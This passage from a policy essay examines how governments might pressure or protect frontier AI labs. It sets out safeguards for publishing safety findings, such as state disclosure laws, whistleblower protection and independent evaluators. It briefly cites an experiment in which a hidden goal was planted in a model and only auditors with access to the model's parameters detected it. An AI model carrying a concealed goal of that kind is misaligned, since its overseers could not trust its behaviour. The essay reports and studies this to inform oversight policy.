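Courts have been less certain than the commission that better regulation would have prevented the disaster. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that the state was not liable, because the tsunami was so much larger than forecast that the seawall that regulators might have ordered would probably not have stopped it. In 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned a ruling that former TEPCO executives owed the company about 13 trillion yen, finding that they could not have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty. These courts were deciding legal liability,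 which requires more than showing that a regulator was too close to a company. Even so, the evidence that the regulator was captured is stronger than the evidence that capture caused the meltdowns.

*Lessons From Fukushima* compares four inquiries into the Fukushima accident and reports that the people who set up each one expected the others to be biased. That makes the inquiries' agreement on major failings by TEPCO and its regulators more convincing.

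In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside METI. Its five commissioners need the Diet's consent, and the law limits its staff's return to departments that promote nuclear power. The new authority has used its independence. It barred TEPCO from operating the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2021 after security failures, and lifted the ban only in December 2023. In November 2024 it refused permission to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because an active fault might run beneath it, its first such refusal. In January 2026 it halted its review of the Hamaoka plant after the operator admitted that it might have selected earthquake data improperly.

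Political pressure returned when energy prices rose. In 2022 the government decided to let some reactors run for more than 60 years, and the authority's staff held undisclosed meetings with METI officials about the change before its commissioners had discussed it. The commissioners approved the new rules by four votes to one in February 2023. The dissenter, a geologist, objected that no new scientific finding justified them. His colleagues regarded the operating limit as a question of energy policy rather than safety, a defensible view, but the limit had been one of the main reforms after Fukushima. The separate regulator has therefore been more independent in decisions about individual plants than in this dispute over national policy.

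Asia Pacific Initiative also criticises "homework style" regulation, in which a regulator sets an operator a series of tasks and treats the plant as safe once the operator has passed. A government could make the same mistake with AI by treating a model as safe because the lab has completed an agreed list of tests.

### Ant Group

Ant Group ran Alipay, a payments app with about a billion users, and officials had let the company expand under fairly light rules. By June 2020 it had arranged loans worth more than 2 trillion yuan, about $300 billion. Banks and other investors had put up around 98 per cent of the money, so Ant earned fees while they carried most of the risk. Chinese regulators had good reason to worry about this, and in September 2020 they began to tighten the rules for financial conglomerates.

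Ant was preparing to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong for more than $34 billion, which would have been the largest initial share sale ever. The securities regulator cleared the Shanghai sale on 21 October. Three days later Ant's founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech in Shanghai with senior financial officials in the audience. He accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop" mentality and called the international Basel banking rules an old people's club.

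On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The same day, officials published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of the loans they made jointly with banks. The Shanghai exchange suspended the sale on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start. It said the meeting and the changed regulatory environment might mean Ant no longer met the conditions for listing.

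The value and discretion conditions are easy to show in Ant's case, and the best evidence for the counterfactual condition is the timing. Ant's prospectus already disclosed the risks in its lending when the regulator approved the share sale, and little changed in the next 13 days except the speech and the official response to it. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed officials, that President Xi Jinping was furious about the speech and personally decided to halt the sale. However, the draft rules covered every online lender, and officials were unlikely to have written them from scratch in the nine days after the speech. In 2021 the government also imposed severe restrictions on private tutoring companies, whose founders had given no such speech. Ant would probably have faced stricter lending rules anyway, but without the speech it would probably have sold its shares first.

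Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, the online retailer he had co-founded, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. He gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and that July the company paid a fine of about 7 billion yuan.

In May 2021 Wang Xing, the head of the food delivery company Meituan, posted an ancient poem about an emperor who burned books. Many readers took it as criticism of the government, and Meituan's shares fell sharply. Wang deleted the post and said he had been referring to business competition. Later that year Alibaba and Tencent each promised 100 billion yuan for social projects after Xi called for "common prosperity". Chinese technology leaders have since mostly avoided criticising regulators openly. Some may never have wanted to criticise them, and the effect of fear of Ma's treatment is hard to separate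 from the effect of tighter limits on speech under Xi.

By 2025 the Chinese government wanted private companies to help grow the economy and develop technology. In February Xi Jinping invited leading entrepreneurs to a televised meeting. Jack Ma sat in the front row, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI lab DeepSeek, also attended. A law that took effect in May promises private companies equal treatment. But the Communist Party controls the courts that would enforce it, so Ma's return looks more like a sign of renewed favour than of legal protection for future critics.

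### Mistral and the EU AI Act

France defended Mistral openly in negotiations over the EU's AI Act, where other governments could oppose its position. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the lab in Paris in April 2023. That June the European Parliament voted to amend the proposed act to include duties for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like chatbots. In November France, Germany and Italy called instead for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Germany also had its own lab, Aleph Alpha, to consider.

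The French government argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, similarly argued that safety rules belong on finished products and that duties on models would favour large American companies with bigger legal departments. A small lab could reasonably fear the cost of complying with such duties.

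Opponents replied that only a model's developer can test it thoroughly or change how it was trained. If the law covered only finished products, they argued, small businesses that built on a model would be responsible for faults they could not see or fix. Critics also objected to the role of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and held shares in it. O denied having a conflict of interest. Thierry Breton, the French EU commissioner responsible for the act, said that Mistral was defending its business rather than the public interest.

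France got only part of what it wanted. The December 2023 compromise imposed some duties on developers of all general-purpose models, with exemptions for open-source ones, and stricter requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In February 2024, soon after member states had approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because they had heard so much about protecting an independent European competitor. Mistral said it remained independent, and the investment was small compared with what it had raised elsewhere.

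The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with them, though weeks earlier its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses. American companies and several governments had also asked for relief, so Mistral was at most one influence among many. In January 2026 the French defence ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models across the armed forces, which makes France a major customer as well as a political defender.

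There is no public evidence that France hid a safety finding about Mistral or demanded the lab's political loyalty in return for defending it. That defence is closer to ordinary industrial policy than to BaFin's complaint against journalists. One negotiation is also too little evidence to show capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The risk to lab independence would come later, if the same officials who promote and buy Mistral's models also have to decide how seriously to take a report of faults in those models.

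### How protection can turn into punishment

In the German, American and Japanese cases, the companies didn't want to publish the bad news. Officials helped them, sometimes unintentionally, by failing to look or by discrediting people who did. The pressure fell mainly on outsiders and junior experts, such as the Financial Times journalists and Sugaoka. Ma, by contrast, wanted to criticise policy, and officials punished his company for it.

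Protection and punishment can reinforce each other. Because regulators had tolerated Ant's lending for years, they had a legitimate complaint ready when Ma offended them. Suppose a minister presents a lab's model as proof of national strength, and the government's testers agree not to disclose a serious flaw in it. If the lab's chief executive later attacks the minister's export policy, officials can cite the flaw and suspend the model. Because the flaw is real, they can plausibly tell a court that they would have acted anyway. A lab that accepts lenient treatment gives officials something to use against it later, and this lab would have been safest publishing the flaw before it accepted the favour. Public ownership of the kind OpenAI has discussed with the US government could make both protection and punishment more likely.

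Officials had limited power over many of the people who exposed the faults. The Financial Times, which investigated Wirecard, is based in London, and China and Europe grounded the MAX before the United States did. American officials likewise have limited power over Britain's AISI when it tests American models. But BaFin's supervisors distrusted Wirecard's critics partly because they were foreign, and a government that sees AI as a race between nations could dismiss a foreign tester's report for the same reason.

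## Evidence on safeguards for independence

Safeguards work by changing at least one term of the publication inequality, v > q · B · (1 − r): the value of publishing (v), the chance of retaliation (q), the benefits that officials could take away (B) or the share of the loss that courts would restore (r). Nobody has measured how safeguards affect frontier labs, so most of the evidence comes from government contractors, newspapers, universities and drug trials.

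### Competitive awards, notice and protests

In a competitive award, the agency announces in advance what it will buy and how it will score the bids. An official who wants to punish a critic then has to mark down a bid that colleagues have also read, so q falls for that contract. Some of the best evidence comes from Ecuador's procurement lottery, where political ties gave firms no sizeable advantage once officials could not choose the winner. But few governments would choose an AI model by lottery, and competition does not control what officials decide after the award. Under the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with labs, most of the spending was decided at that later stage.

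Notice and a hearing protect a firm that an agency wants to exclude. Under the usual US procedure for barring a firm from federal contracts, the agency must give its reasons and consider the firm's reply before making a final decision. This lowers q, because a vindictive official must state a reason that the firm can test against the facts.

Anthropic received no notice or hearing before its exclusion. That helped it win before Judge Lin but not in the D.C. Circuit, which applied the 2018 Act. That act lets an agency head delay notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Officials are the first to judge what is urgent, so the protection may be weakest in defence disputes.

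In the 2025 fiscal year, companies filed 1,688 contract protests with the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO decided 380 on their merits and upheld 53 of those, or 14 per cent (Crowell & Moring, *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report*, 2025). Yet protesters got some relief in 52 per cent of cases. The higher figure includes cases in which the agency corrected its own decision before the GAO ruled (Bleicher, Broder and colleagues, *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics*, 2025). That correction may be only a new evaluation, in which the protester can lose again.

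The GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies almost always comply. In November 2026 the GAO reported that agencies had fully carried out every recommendation from the previous fiscal year's protests. The GAO stopped all protest work for 43 days in autumn 2025, when its funding lapsed in a government shutdown, and 249 open cases had to wait.

For a single contract, then, a protest can raise r considerably. But if Canayaz and colleagues are right, successful protesters lose later contracts. Bleicher and colleagues report that filings have fallen by 39 per cent since 2016, which could be because agencies are making fewer mistakes or because companies have become more afraid of their customers. Congress has since added another deterrent, a "loser pays" provision in the 2026 defence act that would penalise some unsuccessful protesters. However, Washington Technology's *Bid protest system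 working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) finds no wave of frivolous protests in the GAO's figures.

Bid protests would help a frontier lab less than they would help an ordinary contractor. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were prototype agreements, and the GAO generally reviews only whether an agency was allowed to use that type of agreement, not which company it chose. A lab also cannot use a protest to challenge an export control or a request to delay a release.

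### Appointees and political donations

An agency can let career officials choose the supplier. These officials normally keep their jobs when the government changes and gain little by punishing its critics, so this should also lower q. American contracts show more signs of favouritism in the agencies closest to the White House, and donors' contracts look more suspicious when an appointee has to take part. But appointees usually still decide what the agency needs, and in Anthropic's case an appointee wrote the risk assessment.

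Career officials can also hold grudges. Most contracting officers are career staff, and they have the clearest motive to punish a company that wins a bid protest. Giving decisions to career staff instead of appointees therefore protects a lab that has criticised the president better than one that has embarrassed the agency.

Since 1940, federal law has barred companies and individuals from making federal campaign contributions while they negotiate or perform federal contracts. Congress acted after reports that agents of the Democratic National Committee had told contractors that their contracts depended on financial support for the party. The ban therefore protects both contractors from demands for money and the public from bribery. It makes public contracts harder to trade for political support, but it does not change what a lab would lose by publishing a finding.

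Three individual contractors challenged the ban, and the full D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld it in July 2015. *Wendy Wagner v. Federal Election Commission* (Garland, 2015) held that the ban served two sufficiently important interests, preventing corruption and protecting merit-based administration. The court reviewed more than a century of scandals and concluded that without the ban, "more money in exchange for contracts would flow", according to the Federal Election Commission's summary (FEC, 2015). Contractors may still volunteer, endorse candidates and host fundraisers.

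The ruling is narrower than the law. Two of the plaintiffs had finished their contracts by then, and the third wanted to give only to federal candidates and parties, so the court decided only whether the law may ban an individual contractor's gifts to those recipients. It did not rule on gifts to super PACs. The law also leaves a large gap, since a corporate contractor's officers, employees and shareholders may give their own money, and the company may set up a political committee that collects money from them. Garland accepted this because Congress could reasonably have decided that banning gifts by everyone associated with a contractor would restrict too much speech.

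Most of the political money linked to frontier labs can pass through that gap. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of three donors who together supplied more than half of what MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that Sam Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. A month before the 2024 election, he also gave the legal maximum of $3,300 to each of two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, who both later played important roles in the dispute over a federal ban on state AI laws. None of these gifts is evidence of a favour, but officials can see which labs' executives give, so a lab may still feel pressure to have a donor among its leaders.

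A narrower rule might close part of the gap. The same court had earlier upheld a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that restricts gifts by municipal finance professionals to officials from whom they hope to get business. Congress could write a similar rule for senior executives at labs that sell to the government. It would probably have to exempt gifts to super PACs, which are the largest, because courts protect independent political spending much more strongly than gifts to candidates.

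### Contractual rights to publish

Before signing a contract, a lab can also negotiate a right to publish its findings. Officials who object to a finding then cannot call its publication a breach, which lowers q. If they cancel the contract over the finding, the lab has grounds to sue, which raises r. They can still choose another supplier when the contract ends.

The main American model is the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 189* (NSDD-189), issued in 1985, on federally funded research. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning from open American science, and they used export rules to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. After a National Academies study found that universities contributed little to the leakage of technology, the Reagan administration made it policy that "to the maximum extent possible,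 the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control, the agency has to classify the work, so officials have no intermediate category for restricting results they merely dislike.

Agencies found ways around the directive almost from the start. Physics Today pointed to a loophole that lets them periodically review research in progress for possible classification. Other agencies wrote restrictions into contracts. Montana State University's *Selected Troublesome/Unacceptable Clauses Related to Information Release and Foreign Nationals* reproduces a Pentagon clause that forbids contractors to release even unclassified information. UTSA's *Objectionable Clauses* includes another that requires contractors to get written permission before publishing any data they produce under the contract.

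The White House reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, but AAU/COGR's *Restrictions on Research Awards*, a report by two associations of research universities, soon described a significant increase in restrictive clauses over three years. A 2008 follow-up with the same title found that universities were still complaining. According to the AAU, one of the two associations, the Pentagon has said that it will not restrict the results of the basic and applied research it funds unless they are classified or another rule applies. This is a substantial concession, though the exception for other rules could be broad.

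These complaints also show that the directive helped, because universities could cite it when asking an agency to remove a clause. But a presidential directive is only a policy, so a later administration can change or ignore it. In July 2026 the AAU (2026) objected that a grant rule proposed by the White House budget office would restrict how researchers communicate their findings.

NSDD-189 would not protect most of a frontier lab's work, because it defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and excludes proprietary research and industrial development. A lab would need to put the same principle into its own contracts and testing agreements, for example through a clause that lets it publish any safety finding unless officials classify the finding by a fixed date and give a written reason. Australian researchers got an agency to give way on a suppression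 clause after long negotiations, and a frontier lab has more bargaining power than a university department. A lab would also have to ask for the right to publish what government testers find, because the executive order on early access to AI models leaves open whether it may.

### Private revenue

Private customers make a lab less dependent on any one official. In the inequality, B shrinks relative to the loss the lab can bear, and v may rise if those customers value honesty.

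The best historical evidence concerns newspapers. Many American papers in the nineteenth century depended on party money and government printing contracts. Petrova (2011), in *Newspapers and Parties*, found that papers were more likely to be independent in places with higher advertising revenues. Prosperous places might have had both more advertising and more readers who disliked party papers, so Petrova also looked at differences in advertising revenue caused by local regulations on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution. Restrictions on billboards, for example, push advertisers towards newspapers regardless of readers' politics. The relationship held, and new papers were also more likely to start as independents where advertising rates were higher. Political conditions also affected whether papers were independent.

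Frontier labs already have the kind of varied revenue that freed those newspapers. It protects them well against losing a government contract, but poorly if officials can stop them from selling to private customers. A nineteenth-century party boss could take away a printing contract but could not easily forbid shopkeepers to advertise. The Commerce Department cut off every customer of Anthropic's newest models with one letter. Selling in many countries might help against a hostile customer, but the June export controls applied to foreign users first.

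### Owners with duties beyond profit

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, kept about 26 per cent of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025, along with the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release.

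These arrangements mainly affect v. Ordinary directors might refuse to risk $2 billion over a finding worth $20 million to shareholders, but directors with a safety mission can consider its value to the public. If a government applied pressure, the trust or the foundation could back an executive who refused to withdraw a report, or replace one who gave in. But neither could issue an export licence, restore lost sales or keep the lab solvent. A government could also bargain with the executives long before the owners heard about it.

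The only severe test of these safeguards so far came from inside the industry. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for Altman's return, and within five days he was back and most of the directors had gone. The board had the legal power to act but could not run the company without employees and investors' money. A government that can threaten the same funding might overcome such a board just as quickly. But employees who dislike government pressure could strengthen the board's position.

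The trust may have contributed to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's clause, but the company's chief executive held the same views, which could explain the refusal on their own. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Two of the first five trustees also left within a year of the trust's announcement. Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, wanted to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Paul Christiano joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. People who understand AI well enough to oversee a lab often work with governments, which makes it hard to find trustees whom officials cannot influence.

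### State laws that require publication

A legal duty to publish changes a lab's decision more directly, because the lab is no longer free to stay silent. Three American states have passed such laws for frontier labs.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of how they assessed those risks and what they found. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The state attorney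 general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

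The laws cover only part of what officials might want to suppress. In California, incident reports go to the state and are exempt from public records requests. Labs may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or national security, though they must describe and justify what they remove. The law also lets labs design many of their own tests. A finding can also embarrass the government without involving a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's report that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 contradicted the case for a federal order, but no state law clearly required the company to publish it.

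### One finding under two rules

Suppose a lab finds that its new model, without safeguards, can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. An official who has just called the model safe is about to decide on the lab's export licence. The invented numbers are the same as before. Publishing the finding is worth $20 million to the lab, which has $2 billion at risk, expects courts to restore half of any loss and puts the chance of retaliation at 10 per cent.

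If publication is voluntary, the expected cost of speaking is again $100 million, so the lab describes the model's risks only in general terms.

Now suppose that the law requires the lab to publish the result when it releases the model. If the lab is caught hiding the result, it pays a $1 million fine and loses customers worth $40 million. The lab puts the chance of being caught at one in four, so concealment costs it an expected $10.25 million. Adding this to the $20 million gives $30.25 million in favour of publishing, still far below $100 million. At this level of fear, the loss from being caught would have to exceed $320 million for the penalty alone to change the lab's decision.

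But the duty may also lower the chance of retaliation. If every lab has to report such results, an official has less reason to treat a report as an attack, just as the annual letters on nuclear weapons make a warning routine. If the chance of retaliation drops to 2 per cent, the expected cost of publishing falls to $20 million and the lab publishes. Without the duty, the lab would publish only if it thought the chance was below 2 per cent. The law's penalties raise that limit only to about 3 per cent, so they matter less here than the law's effect on officials.

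If the model can help somebody make a weapon, an official's decision to restrict it because of the report could also be sensible rather than retaliatory. The lab would still lose the sales, so a duty to publish gives labs a reason to test less thoroughly or to choose tests that their models are likely to pass.

Evidence from medicine suggests that a legal duty to report results is not enough on its own. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked more than 4,000 trials and found that 41 per cent had reported on time and 64 per cent had reported at all. The government could have imposed fines but had not. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, perhaps because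 they had staff to handle the paperwork and had other business before the same regulator. There are so few frontier labs that a state could easily notice if one failed to file a report, but it would find it harder to notice if a test was missing from a report.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could remove these duties by overriding the state laws. In 2025 a proposed ban on state AI regulation was left out of the president's budget bill. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would freeze state laws on AI development and require twice-yearly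 audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

Senate negotiators have worked on a different draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The White House also wants to stop the state laws. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts, and a dispute over Colorado's AI law had already reached court by October.

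Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026, so California's law remained in force and the other two were due to start on time. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). For lab independence, the wording of a standard would matter more than whether it was federal or state. A federal duty to publish would cover every lab and could be harder for a federal official to resent. But if labs had to report only to the Commerce Department, the public would depend for information on the same officials who decide on the labs' export licences.

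### Protection for whistleblowers

A whistleblower law makes concealment riskier. In the example, if protecting employees raised the chance of exposure from one in four to one in two, the expected cost of hiding the finding would double to $20.5 million. The lab would then publish if it thought the chance of retaliation was below about 4 per cent.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. SB 53 does not list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients of these reports, so the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October might find it hard to rely on the law to protect their contacts with METR, whatever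 other protections they have.

Whistleblowers expose misconduct, but their careers usually suffer for it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed about 17 per cent of them. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in health care, where the law can reward people who report false claims against the government. This suggests that financial rewards encourage reporting more than protection alone does, though health care differs from other industries in many ways.

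It also matters who receives a report. Japanese officials gave Kei Sugaoka's name to TEPCO, the company he had reported. A lab employee whose finding embarrasses the federal government would have reason to avoid a federal authority, so SB 53's most useful feature here may be that it also names a state attorney general as a recipient. Employees on classified contracts have fewer options because they risk prosecution if they give secret material to a state official.

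### Evaluators outside the executive branch

Officials gain less by silencing a lab if an independent evaluator can find and publish the same danger. The evaluator is like an additional newspaper in Besley and Prat's model. The lab also loses less by publishing, because it can expect the danger to become public anyway.

The United States has no official evaluator of this kind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a think-tank commentary, points out that every government body able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch, which also controls the labs' contracts, export licences and antitrust cases. It mainly warns that officials might get a lab to build a model that secretly favours them. Officials might not need to ask, since companies learn to anticipate what a regulator wants. The same argument applies to findings that officials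 would rather not see.

The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that Congress have the Government Accountability Office, or a new body with similar protection, test AI models for hidden loyalties. Either would report to Congress and publish where possible. The foundation thinks labs might cooperate, because a lab that outsiders regularly test can truthfully tell an official that the testers would detect a hidden loyalty. This is plausible but untested, and it depends on the testers having deep access. In an experiment described in the foundation's commentary, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors who could examine the model's parameters and training data found the goal, but a team that could only ask it questions did not.

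The GAO has advantages for this work. It has criticised agencies under administrations of both parties, and it documented the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. But it has little experience testing AI models, and it depends on Congress for money. The shutdown that stopped its protest work would presumably have stopped any model evaluations too. An evaluator with several funders would be safer, as JASON's survival suggests.

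Private evaluators such as METR do not answer to officials but need the labs' permission to examine unreleased models. Britain's AISI answers to another government, though it also relies on the labs for access. Illinois's auditors will have a legal mandate from 2028, but if the labs choose and pay them, they may face the same conflict of interest as EY, which approved Wirecard's accounts for years.

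### Independence and public control

Stronger safeguards could also make labs harder to govern. A frontier lab can affect the safety of people who never chose to use its products, and its leaders are not elected. If a trust protects a lab's directors, private customers make the lab rich and courts restore what it loses, an elected government may struggle to control it even when there are good reasons to. A lab could also describe ordinary regulation as retaliation to delay it. Anthropic would have had an incentive to criticise the June export controls whether or not the danger was serious.

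This objection is stronger against some safeguards than others. Notice and hearings help a government avoid mistakes and still let it exclude a supplier. A ban on contractors' donations reduces labs' political power. But private wealth and unusual ownership protect a lab from honest officials as well as vindictive ones, because an owner or trustee who can resist an improper demand can also resist a proper one.

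Disclosure duties constrain both labs and officials. A lab that has to publish its test results cannot hide a danger to protect its sales, and an official cannot easily get it to hide one to protect a policy. Elected legislatures wrote the state laws that impose these duties, so the duties are also a form of public control. Disclosure also gives courts and voters some of the facts they need to judge whether a restriction was reasonable.

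Disclosure does not settle who should decide how the military uses a model, and it does not protect a lab that refuses a contract or criticises a minister. Officials can also use disclosure rules to apply political pressure by enforcing them only against their critics. The Senate draft raises the same problem on a larger scale. A power to block unsafe models could give the public more control over labs, provided that Congress sets criteria, requires written reasons and allows an appeal to somebody outside the deciding department. Without those limits, officials would have one more valuable permission to grant or refuse.
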